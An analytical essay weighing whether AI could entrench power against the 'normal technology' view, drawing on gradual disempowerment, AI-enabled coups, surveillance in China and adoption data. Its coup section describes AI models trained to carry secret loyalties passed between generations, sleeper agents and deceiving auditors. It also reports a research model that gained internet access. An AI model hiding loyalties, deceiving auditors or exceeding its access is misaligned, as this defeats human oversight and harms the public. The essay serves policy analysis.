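Even if citizens had AI agents on their side, somebody in power would still have to repair the institutions, and would need a reason to do it. One reason has always been that governments and firms needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a ruler who treated these people badly enough faced strikes, unpaid taxes, desertion or revolution. Some critics think AI could take that reason away. While Hartzog and Silbey worry about offices whose staff want them to work well, these critics worry that the people at the top may stop needing the staff, and eventually the public.

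Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the argument most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to people losing influence step by step as AI takes over work and decisions, without any machine seizing power. They think AI differs in kind from earlier technology. Power looms and calculators took over particular tasks, but somebody still had to decide what to weave and which sums mattered, so human work moved to whatever the machines could not do. AI that can do most mental work can also do the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through electrification and computers, but they argue that AI may end that stability.

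Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with their wishes both deliberately, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and as a side effect of being needed. On their account, states extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers, and even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its police. They think this second influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Historians could reasonably object that ideas and campaigns also won those rights, but the argument requires only that states' dependence on people was a substantial cause.

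### Economy, culture and state

In the economy, the process starts with competition, because a firm that lets AI choose suppliers and investments will often beat one that waits for a manager's approval. A company can also copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a new engineer takes years to train. Employing people means paying payroll taxes and following employment law, and AI brings few equivalent burdens. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and gives firms more reason to automate. As wages shrink relative to the economy, ordinary people control a smaller share of spending.

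Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through shares or a basic income, but they direct less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is harder to correct in time, because growth figures would look excellent while it happened.

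Their account of culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out. AI systems can write, recommend and respond to cultural material themselves, so an ideology that spread through machines would not face this limit. Their example is mild. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an unstable, manipulative persona called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But people spread Sydney because they found it interesting, so the example is weak support for the idea that culture could spread without people.

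The state depends on people for money and force. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits how cruel a government can be to the population they come from. AI could do some police and military work, and it could make protests easier to predict and prevent.

A government that relies less on taxing workers loses less revenue when they strike. Suppose it gets 80% of its revenue from wages and workers' spending, and a general strike halts half of that. It loses 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If taxes on AI profits later supply most of the revenue, and wages and workers' spending only 20%, the same strike costs it 10%. Most of the leverage would then belong to the owners of AI companies, who could threaten to withhold investment or move abroad.

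Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil, whose governments can leave citizens untaxed and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The AI version of the argument is often called "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse of oil economics. It adds that a government has less reason to pay for its citizens' schools when it earns little from their work, a mechanism the strike example leaves out. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. The curse may therefore mainly affect countries whose institutions were already weak, although Norway may also have avoided it because it still needs Norwegians to do nearly everything else.

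### When one repair moves the problem elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels that let these systems correct each other carry bad influence as easily as good. Voters can make the state tax AI profits, and the state can regulate media companies. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both law and public attitudes.

They also think fixing one problem can create another. If wages collapse, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But the government used to depend on people's taxes, and people would now depend on its payments. It could punish a region or group by cutting them off. Putting officials in charge of policing AI-generated media creates a similar problem, because those officials then influence what voters hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state helps only if AI has not already distorted what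 they believe.

This part of the argument matters most for entrenchment. The toy model left open whether some institutions might grow stronger while others weaken. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect them to weaken together: the same incentive to replace people acts on every institution at once, and strengthening one puts a greater burden on the others.

However, the income example is weaker evidence than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Pensioners already depend on state payments, yet many governments are still afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still need the pensioners' children to work. Present data can't settle this, because no modern country has stopped needing most of its adults.

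### Coups with fewer accomplices

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a coup using AI could remove people's check on power more quickly. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep working. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be.

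AI could remove the need for human accomplices in a coup if leaders can make it loyal to them. In one scenario, an army facing a rival power rushes to buy robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots would not have to replace the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other units stayed out of the way.

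The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company whose researchers are AI systems could tell them to hide a loyalty in the next model, and each generation could pass it on until the armed forces were using one of the models. Researchers have already trained small "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until a chosen moment, though such deception is still basic. A small group could also keep the best systems for hacking and strategy to itself.

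Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this required AI far more capable than any that existed. The gap has since narrowed, for example in persuasion, one of the abilities Forethought listed.

The report's slower path, democratic backsliding, requires less of AI. Most governments have too few staff to enforce all their laws. Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants, nearly all of which break some minor rule, and inspectors can visit 50 a year. A mayor who wants to punish the owners who funded a rival has to persuade the inspectors to go after them, and one of them may talk to a reporter. Software that searches all 1,000 files and drafts the charges does most of the work and leaves far fewer potential witnesses. Replacing staff would be most dangerous in bodies that exist to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions.

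Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that auditors check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control enough AI weapons for a coup. They admit that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these protections. They still expect the protections to help, partly because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up.

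### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without any coup. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she writes that large projects have always needed many people to cooperate, and that those people must find the project at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. A small group with a big enough AI workforce would not need to convince all those people. Its members could also grow rich enough to bypass institutions and confuse the public about what was happening. She expects these processes to reinforce one another.

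In a December 2025 podcast interview with Qureshi, she described what this might look like in the United States. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates. They use AI systems that technology companies run and bias toward candidates who suit those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few people decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

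This differs from Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which power may end up with no human at all. It is also closer to familiar politics, and so easier to doubt. Almost everyone would lose from such an arrangement, including most people who are powerful now, and they would presumably try to stop it. Hadshar accepts that this is a serious objection, but replies that change may be too fast to follow and that journalists and judges will have to rely on AI to keep up. She also lists things that could spread power out, such as strong competition between AI companies and tools that help large groups coordinate.

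Her argument depends heavily on further progress in AI. She told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a government against its people concerns facial recognition, a much simpler technology than more advanced AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese police used it. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

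Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is, 18 extra incidents in a quarter, compared with an average of two or three, were associated with roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

A third cause, such as rapid local growth, might have driven both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder and rain affect whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but a storm gives the police no separate reason to buy software. Using only the unrest predicted by weather, they found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

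The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more facial recognition. Similar systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the difference probably wasn't due to these places being richer or more modern.

Security agencies that bought more AI also went on to hire fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs that complement the software. Firms that won their first security contract after high unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, a rise of 48.6%, and many of these were for commercial customers. Unrest therefore led to spending that improved the technology police could buy.

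Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. China was an autocracy before it bought the technology, so their study cannot show that AI would turn a democracy into one. But the study does document a harm that makes itself harder to correct. Some scholars think reports of local unrest help Beijing learn what its local officials are doing. If they are right, fewer protests also mean that fewer abuses come to light.

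Newer papers describe more uses of AI but measure less. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews surveillance, predictive policing and the international trade in such tools, and argues that AI sharply cuts the labour needed to watch a population. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) covers Russia's Oculus system, which finds forbidden text online and monitors the people who share it, and OpenAI's ban on accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The same users had ChatGPT write sales material about passing the results to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad, and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. Without ChatGPT they would have needed a programmer, a copywriter and an analyst, any of whom might have refused or exposed the work. OpenAI acted as a check by banning the accounts, but no company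 can cut off someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

### People stay in control, but which people?

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise that AI will make human work unnecessary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they predict that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Before the Industrial Revolution most work was manual, whereas factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. The essay quotes the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, whose work also includes inspecting the vehicle, securing the load, making repairs and talking to customers. These tasks are harder to automate than motorway driving. Somebody will also have to specify exactly what an AI system should do, and in outsourced software projects such specification is a large part of the work.

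Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of the effort to keep AI under human control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because they think such approval either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. With the second point, they concede some of what Kulveit and colleagues claim about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, and limiting each system's access to what its task requires.

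If the normal-technology view is right that people will have jobs controlling AI, much of the argument that rulers and firms will depend less on people fails. Those workers would still earn wages, pay taxes and be able to strike. This is the view's strongest reply here, and it rests on a prediction about labour markets that data can eventually confirm or refute.

The essay's prediction that people will stay in control of AI is much weaker as a claim about safety, because it leaves open how many controllers there will be and whom they will work for. The Chinese police forces did roughly what the essay predicts, hiring fewer officers and relying more on skilled staff who work with software. People stayed in control, and the government got better at preventing protest.

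The number of officials an illegal order needs matters because each one can refuse or expose it. Suppose each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply quietly is about 1 in 38,000 if the order needs 100 officials and 35% if it needs ten. The true figures would differ because officials influence each other and leaders choose loyal ones, but a leader can also find ten loyal people far more easily than 100.

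The market doesn't solve this either, because it rewards AI that reliably does what its owner wants. An audit that reports only to the owner also helps the owner. "AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis, so it doesn't directly address a coup by robot soldiers. A coup leader would want obedient AI, and Forethought points out that its coup scenarios don't depend on whether developers learn to make AI obey.

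More oversight still leaves the question of who does the overseeing. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of audits for hidden loyalties, which could stop a company from planning a coup but could also stop a well-meaning company from keeping a way to switch off its systems if a government abused them. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to abusive controllers is therefore decentralisation, which works only if AI leaves enough separate people with real power.

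### Resistance

People may also fight back before they lose their leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He says they include only feedback loops that make things worse and leave out those that slow or reverse a harm. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules about AI. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, and may organise better than weavers did. Countries also differ, and he thinks the European Union's labour protections could absorb much of the shock, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

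Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when expectations about powerful AI change politics enough to redirect AI, possibly long before the technology arrives. In the toy model, c would then be negative, at least for a while, because harm or the fear of it leads people to make more corrections.

His criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that surveillance and AI labour would make resistance less effective. But they say little about the years before that happens, when strikes can still hurt employers because they need their workers, as studios needed their writers in 2023. If resistance works mainly while people are still necessary, much depends on whether they act early, and Jedlička gives good reasons to think some will.

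He is cautious about how it would end, since a failed revolt can strengthen its targets. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of trusting that societies will recover because the ones we know about did.

### What each mechanism needs

These mechanisms need very different levels of ability and use. The last column is a rough judgement about the systems of late 2026.

| Mechanism | What AI must do | How widely it must be in use | Present systems |
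|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking protesters | Recognise faces, sort text, map contacts | One police force | Sufficient, with measured effects in China |
| Selective enforcement | Search records and draft cases | A few agencies | Probably sufficient for much of the work |
| Replacing officials who might refuse | Run a department with few people checking | Agencies that restrain the government | Partly sufficient |
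| Culture that doesn't need people | Make, choose and respond to most cultural material | Most media | Early signs only |
| A state that doesn't need taxpayers | Do most paid work | The whole economy | Insufficient |
| Concentration without a coup | Staff huge organisations, with the best systems in few hands | Leading companies and governments | Insufficient |
| Secret loyalties | Build new models unsupervised and deceive auditors | AI companies, then armies or ministries | Small demonstrations |
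| Coup with robot soldiers | Replace infantry | The equivalent of a few battalions | Insufficient |

The first two rows need no further progress and very little diffusion, because a single police force or city government can adopt a tool without the rest of the economy changing. The normal-technology view relies on the slow reorganisation of factories and offices, which would not delay these two cases much but would delay the emergence of a state that no longer needs taxpayers, perhaps by decades.

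The order of these changes could matter as much as their speed. Governments can already buy surveillance tools that discourage protest, while the loss of people's economic leverage is further off. Citizens who want to prevent that loss would therefore have to organise under effective surveillance.

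## The reply that AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt

Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that dangerous uses of AI are likely to spread slowly. People try AI first in tasks like marketing emails, where a mistake does little harm. Hospitals, courts and their regulators hold AI back from diagnoses and prison sentences, where a mistake can do great harm, until somebody has shown that it works. If this pattern holds, the institutions that correct errors will have years to prepare for the uses that could damage them.

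The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on an earlier study in which Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors collected about 50 applications of predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do. The applications included tools that predict crime, insurance risk and child abuse. Most relied on regression, a statistical method decades older than modern AI, with a small set of hand-picked inputs. None used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, since nobody can test a complicated model on every situation in which it will be used. They predict that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

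Regulation also slows the spread of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Elsewhere in the economy, AI spreads slowly because some knowledge is unwritten and organisations take time to restructure, which also slowed the adoption of electricity in factories.

### Switching a tool on

Epic's sepsis tool illustrates the difference between deployment and diffusion. Deployment puts a product in front of its users, which Epic had done once doctors saw the tool's alerts. Diffusion would have meant doctors trusting the alerts enough to act on them, hospitals reorganising treatment around them, and somebody settling who was responsible for a missed case. Since the tool missed most cases, hospitals had good reason not to take those steps.

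But hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers showed how badly it performed, so caution did not keep it out. Feedback exposed the problem, because a patient either develops sepsis or doesn't, and researchers could compare the alerts with the records.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that enthusiasts confuse deployment with diffusion. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix did. But Instagram is a social network, which is of little use until other people join, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million.

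Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about medicine. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

### How the 2025 figures have aged

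The 2025 essay's best evidence of shallow use came from an August 2024 survey, which found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The same economists have kept repeating the survey, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their later results. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. The share of work hours it assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours that workers thought it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. The starting figure of 4.1% is above the essay's range for roughly the same period, so this series seems to count hours differently, and only its trend is safe to use.

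Survey estimates of the number of users also differ. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two other organisations in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly.

AI-assisted hours grew quickly, by about 54% in under two years, though from a low base. If AI keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, it will assist half of all work hours in about 35 years; if it keeps the same percentage growth, it will take a little over eight. These calculations aren't forecasts, but seven quarters of data are too few to tell whether adoption will take the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect or much less time.

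Use is shallow within individual tasks too. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. Adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations, but did not exceed 70% for any task. It was lowest in personal services and in tasks involving manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Some of this work involves care or safety, where Bick and colleagues think responsibility or liability may limit use. That fits the normal-technology view well. But they also found that workers who had used AI for some tasks tended to take it up for others, which suggests use will deepen as people gain experience.

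Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to more than two thirds, because the surveys count different things. The Census Bureau asks American employers of every size whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, shows the share rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Firms seem to have predicted their own adoption well. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% used AI around the turn of the year and adoption was on course to reach 22% within six months. The late July figure was 21.8%.

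Other counts are higher. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half, based on an index that the company Ramp builds from corporate spending. The index does not measure how much each business uses AI.

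In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected a modest productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

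Firms are also adopting agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

One figure from the guide is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that, nearly a year after the release of "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users had used them on any given day. By then OpenAI had started choosing the model for its users. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in August 2025 that daily use among people on the free plan had risen from under 1% to 7% within days of GPT-5's launch. Use rose because OpenAI changed the default, without users changing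 their habits. Users' habits do little to slow the spread of AI when someone else makes the decision.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Vinsel (2026) still finds the overall pattern of adoption ordinary, even boring. He thinks people learn about a tool from early adopters, try it, and keep it only if it proves useful. He adds that when a manager orders people to use a tool, the manager is really the one adopting it.

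In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) doubt that present data can show how fast AI will spread. Small effects on productivity could mean that firms are integrating AI slowly, or that larger gains will come later, as they did with electricity. People who expect rapid diffusion think that far more capable systems could remove the obstacles to their own adoption. Narayanan disagrees, saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

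### Slow on average

Even if AI takes decades to transform the economy, the reply must also show that AI will spread slowly in the places where it could keep a society from correcting its mistakes. Average adoption rates are weak evidence about those places. Imagine a country of 30 million workers whose national police force employs 20,000 people. If everyone in the force started using AI for all their work tomorrow, the share of the country's work hours that AI assists would rise by less than 0.07 percentage points, yet the force might now be able to identify everyone who attended a protest.

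In the federal courts, for example, the workload from self-represented cases more than doubled at a time when AI assisted only about one work hour in twenty. AI's contribution to that rise is uncertain. But a court's workload depends on what litigants do, so it can grow even if the court itself doesn't adopt AI.

Health care also complicates the reply. In the last Census survey before its wording changed, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three percentage points more than employers overall. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that most of this use is mundane, and their figures on second opinions support that view. But the share of businesses using AI does not establish whether the risk is high or low.

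Hospitals adopt AI slowly because a hospital that harms its patients can face lawsuits, the errors eventually appear in its records, and a regulator can refuse approval. These checks are weaker when a police force uses facial recognition. If the software picks out the wrong person, the mistake mostly harms that person rather than the force. If it discourages a thousand people from protesting, their absence won't appear in any record as a mistake. Officers also take orders, so a few senior officials can make Vinsel's adoption decision for everyone else.

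Regulation has a similar gap. The EU AI Act, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as slowing high-risk uses, excludes systems that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The essay sets military AI aside, and any prediction it makes about surveillance has to rest on constraints designed for hospitals and cars.

The clearest measurements of state adoption come from China, where police bought facial recognition within months of local unrest. Evidence from the United States consists mainly of contracts. Wired reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed in April 2025 to pay Palantir, a data-analysis company, about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform for selecting people to arrest and tracking deportations. The agency added the work to an existing Palantir contract and wanted a prototype by late September, about five months later. It is unclear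 how much of the platform is AI in the modern sense.

The Defense Department has moved quickly too. In June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million as an "other transaction", a type of deal that Congress has exempted from most procurement rules. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly apply their own distinction here. Giving three million people access is deployment, and many of them may hardly use the tools. Large government software projects have a poor record, and some of these tools will probably fail as the sepsis predictor did. Nobody outside the agencies can check, because the Census survey covers businesses and much military and intelligence use is secret. The evidence therefore shows that agencies can buy AI quickly, but not how thoroughly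 these agencies have absorbed it.

The essay itself includes examples of hasty government adoption. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and the Department of Government Efficiency, set up in 2025 to cut federal spending, used AI in many ways that Narayanan and Kapoor call dubious. They also worry about governments that adopt AI too slowly, because citizens then rely on private companies with less accountability. The same government can be too slow in one area and too hasty in another, taking years to approve a tool that helps people claim benefits while its immigration agency gets a new system in months.

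Coding agents may weaken procurement as a check. Nearly a third of respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with these tools. An agency that builds its own software needs no supplier and publishes no contract for journalists to find.

The survey of 50 predictive applications poses another problem for the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to argue that modern methods spread slowly, but they also say that the applications themselves have proliferated. Officials were scoring people with regression before transformers existed. If a decades-old method is enough to decide whom to investigate, the slow spread of newer methods protects the public less than it appears to.

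### What institutions have done with the time so far

The reply that AI spreads slowly also depends on institutions adapting, and some have. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the three laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

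| Measure | Timing | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days | No compulsory outside audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Requires safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
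| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, in force January 2027 | Requires annual independent audits of large developers | Audits start in 2028 |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced October and November 2026 | Gives outside researchers access to company systems and staff | Voluntary, and the companies can redact reports |
| OpenAI's pauses | August and September 2026 | Stopped some or all frontier training | The company decided when to stop and restart |

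California had a frontier AI law in force a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which is fairly quick for a legislature. Two AI companies have also let in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, an evaluation group, access like that of employees, and that it could not veto what they publish. OpenAI described similar agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), though it can ask for delays as well as redactions.

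OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access. Proponents of the normal-technology view hope for this pattern, in which someone notices a failure, stops the process and adds a safeguard. However, it is far harder for courts or voters to correct a company than for the company to correct its own laboratory.

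These measures mostly address the severe accidents or misuse that a few developers' models might cause, which is a different danger from the one in the entrenchment objection. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. None of the five measures limits what a police force may buy or how a welfare office may decide a claim. The state laws count as adaptation and may build expertise useful elsewhere, but they are weak evidence that institutions are protecting their own ability to correct harm.

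A smaller California law is better evidence. In April 2024 the police-equipment company Axon launched Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found in July 2025 that the product did not keep the original draft, so a defence lawyer cross-examining the officer could not tell the officer's words from the software's. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 524, which requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft. Institutions therefore corrected the kind of harm the critics fear about 18 months after the product appeared, though only in one state.

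Narayanan and Kapoor would add that state legislatures passed dozens of the 700 AI bills introduced in 2024, and that most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI.

In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His tone softened in the autumn of 2026, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). State laws that survive this opposition may still be hard to extend from developers to government agencies, since the agencies' leaders would have to accept the limits.

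Politics has even affected how the spread of AI is measured. Willison noticed that, from 19 October 2026, the Census Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in its question to firms, as an executive order required, and added a note giving the old name. The share of firms answering yes slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and reached 25.0% in the next, so the change seems to have done little damage to the data. But the Bureau had already changed the question in November 2025, to cover any business function rather than only the production of goods and services. The official series therefore has two breaks within a year, which makes it harder to tell whether AI is still spreading slowly.

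### What a delay is worth

In the toy model, slow diffusion keeps new harm low for longer, but the drift past the tipping point took about 36 years, so a process that lasts decades can still end badly. What happens during the delay matters more. Suppose slow diffusion keeps new harm at 0.05 a year for 20 years, after which new harm rises to 0.11. Suppose also that c = 1, meaning harm can disable correction completely. Institutions start with a correction capacity of 0.4 and need at least 0.44 to withstand the rise.

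If institutions improve by half a percent a year, their capacity reaches about 0.442 by the end of the delay, and harm levels off at a high 0.47. If they weaken by half a percent a year, their capacity falls to about 0.362, and harm grows without limit once the rise arrives. Just before the rise, harm is about 0.13 in the society with improving institutions and 0.17 in the one with weakening institutions, a gap few people in either would notice.

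## The reply that power is spread among many actors

A slow decline in one institution may go unnoticed inside it, but a society can withstand that if enough other institutions notice the failure and step in. Defenders of the normal-technology view can therefore point out that power is spread among many governments, firms and courts. An official who bribes one regulator still faces the others, and a company that biases its own chatbot can't bias its competitors' chatbots. It would be very hard for anyone to disable all of these institutions.

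The end of the Dutch welfare scandal roughly fits this reply. The agency that accused parents of fraud gave them no remedy for years, but journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### Several regulators and several models

Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread power among regulators as well as companies, an approach they call polycentricity in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think a country should have a varied set of regulators, ideally competing with one another, with no single body in charge of everything. If a health insurer's software wrongly rejects claims and the insurance commissioner has become too friendly with the insurer, a consumer-protection office or a state attorney general could still bring a case, and a patient could still sue.

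Competition among regulators is the weaker part of the proposal, because companies may be able to choose the most lenient one. In 2007 the large American mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a federal regulator that many people considered lenient, and Congress abolished that regulator after the financial crisis. Polycentricity seems safer when several regulators have authority over a company and it can't opt out of any of them.

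Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation for similar reasons. It would create what security researchers call a software monoculture. Banks, hospitals and ministries would all rely on the same few models, and one flaw could reach all of them, as with the Windows worms.

They also think nonproliferation makes a society brittle. A policy of keeping strong models in a few hands stops working if somebody leaks a model's weights, if a rival country learns to train its own, or if the developers' alignment methods fail. By then, governments may have neglected the defences that work no matter who has the model. Since only researchers at a few companies would have deep access to the best models, fewer people could study their safety.

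Open-weight models make variety easier, but monoculture can still arise if most users choose the same one. If most hospitals downloaded the same model, they would share its flaws, and the developer could not repair their copies. By contrast, a company that hosts a closed model can fix it for every customer at once.

### Independent as well as numerous

Pluralism works only if the actors are independent. Suppose a newspaper, a regulator, a court, a parliamentary committee and a union could each correct an abuse, and each fails one time in five. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125.

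Now suppose that, one time in ten, something disables all five at once, such as a government taking control of them or a fault in an AI system they all use. The chance that all five fail is then at least 10%, over 300 times higher than before. Adding more bodies barely helps, because the shared cause disables the new ones too.

| Number of checks | Chance that a shared cause disables them all | Chance that every check fails |
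|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 4% |
| 5 | none | 0.03% |
| 10 | none | 0.00001% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 10.03% |
| 50 | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 5.03% |

With these invented probabilities, two independent checks are safer than fifty that share a weakness. A government that can fund only one reform would do better to halve the risk from the shared weakness than to create another 45 watchdogs.

The table also assumes that any one body can correct the abuse alone. Often several have to act in turn, as when a reporter exposes a bribe, a prosecutor brings charges and a judge convicts. If each does their part four times in five and their failures are independent, the process succeeds only about half the time. If there are two newspapers, two prosecutors' offices and two courts, and only one of each has to act, it succeeds 88% of the time. A country with a hundred newspapers but only one prosecutor,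 whom the president can dismiss, is therefore less pluralist than it looks.

### How few suppliers there are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch works partly from company disclosures and analysts' reports, so the exact share is uncertain.

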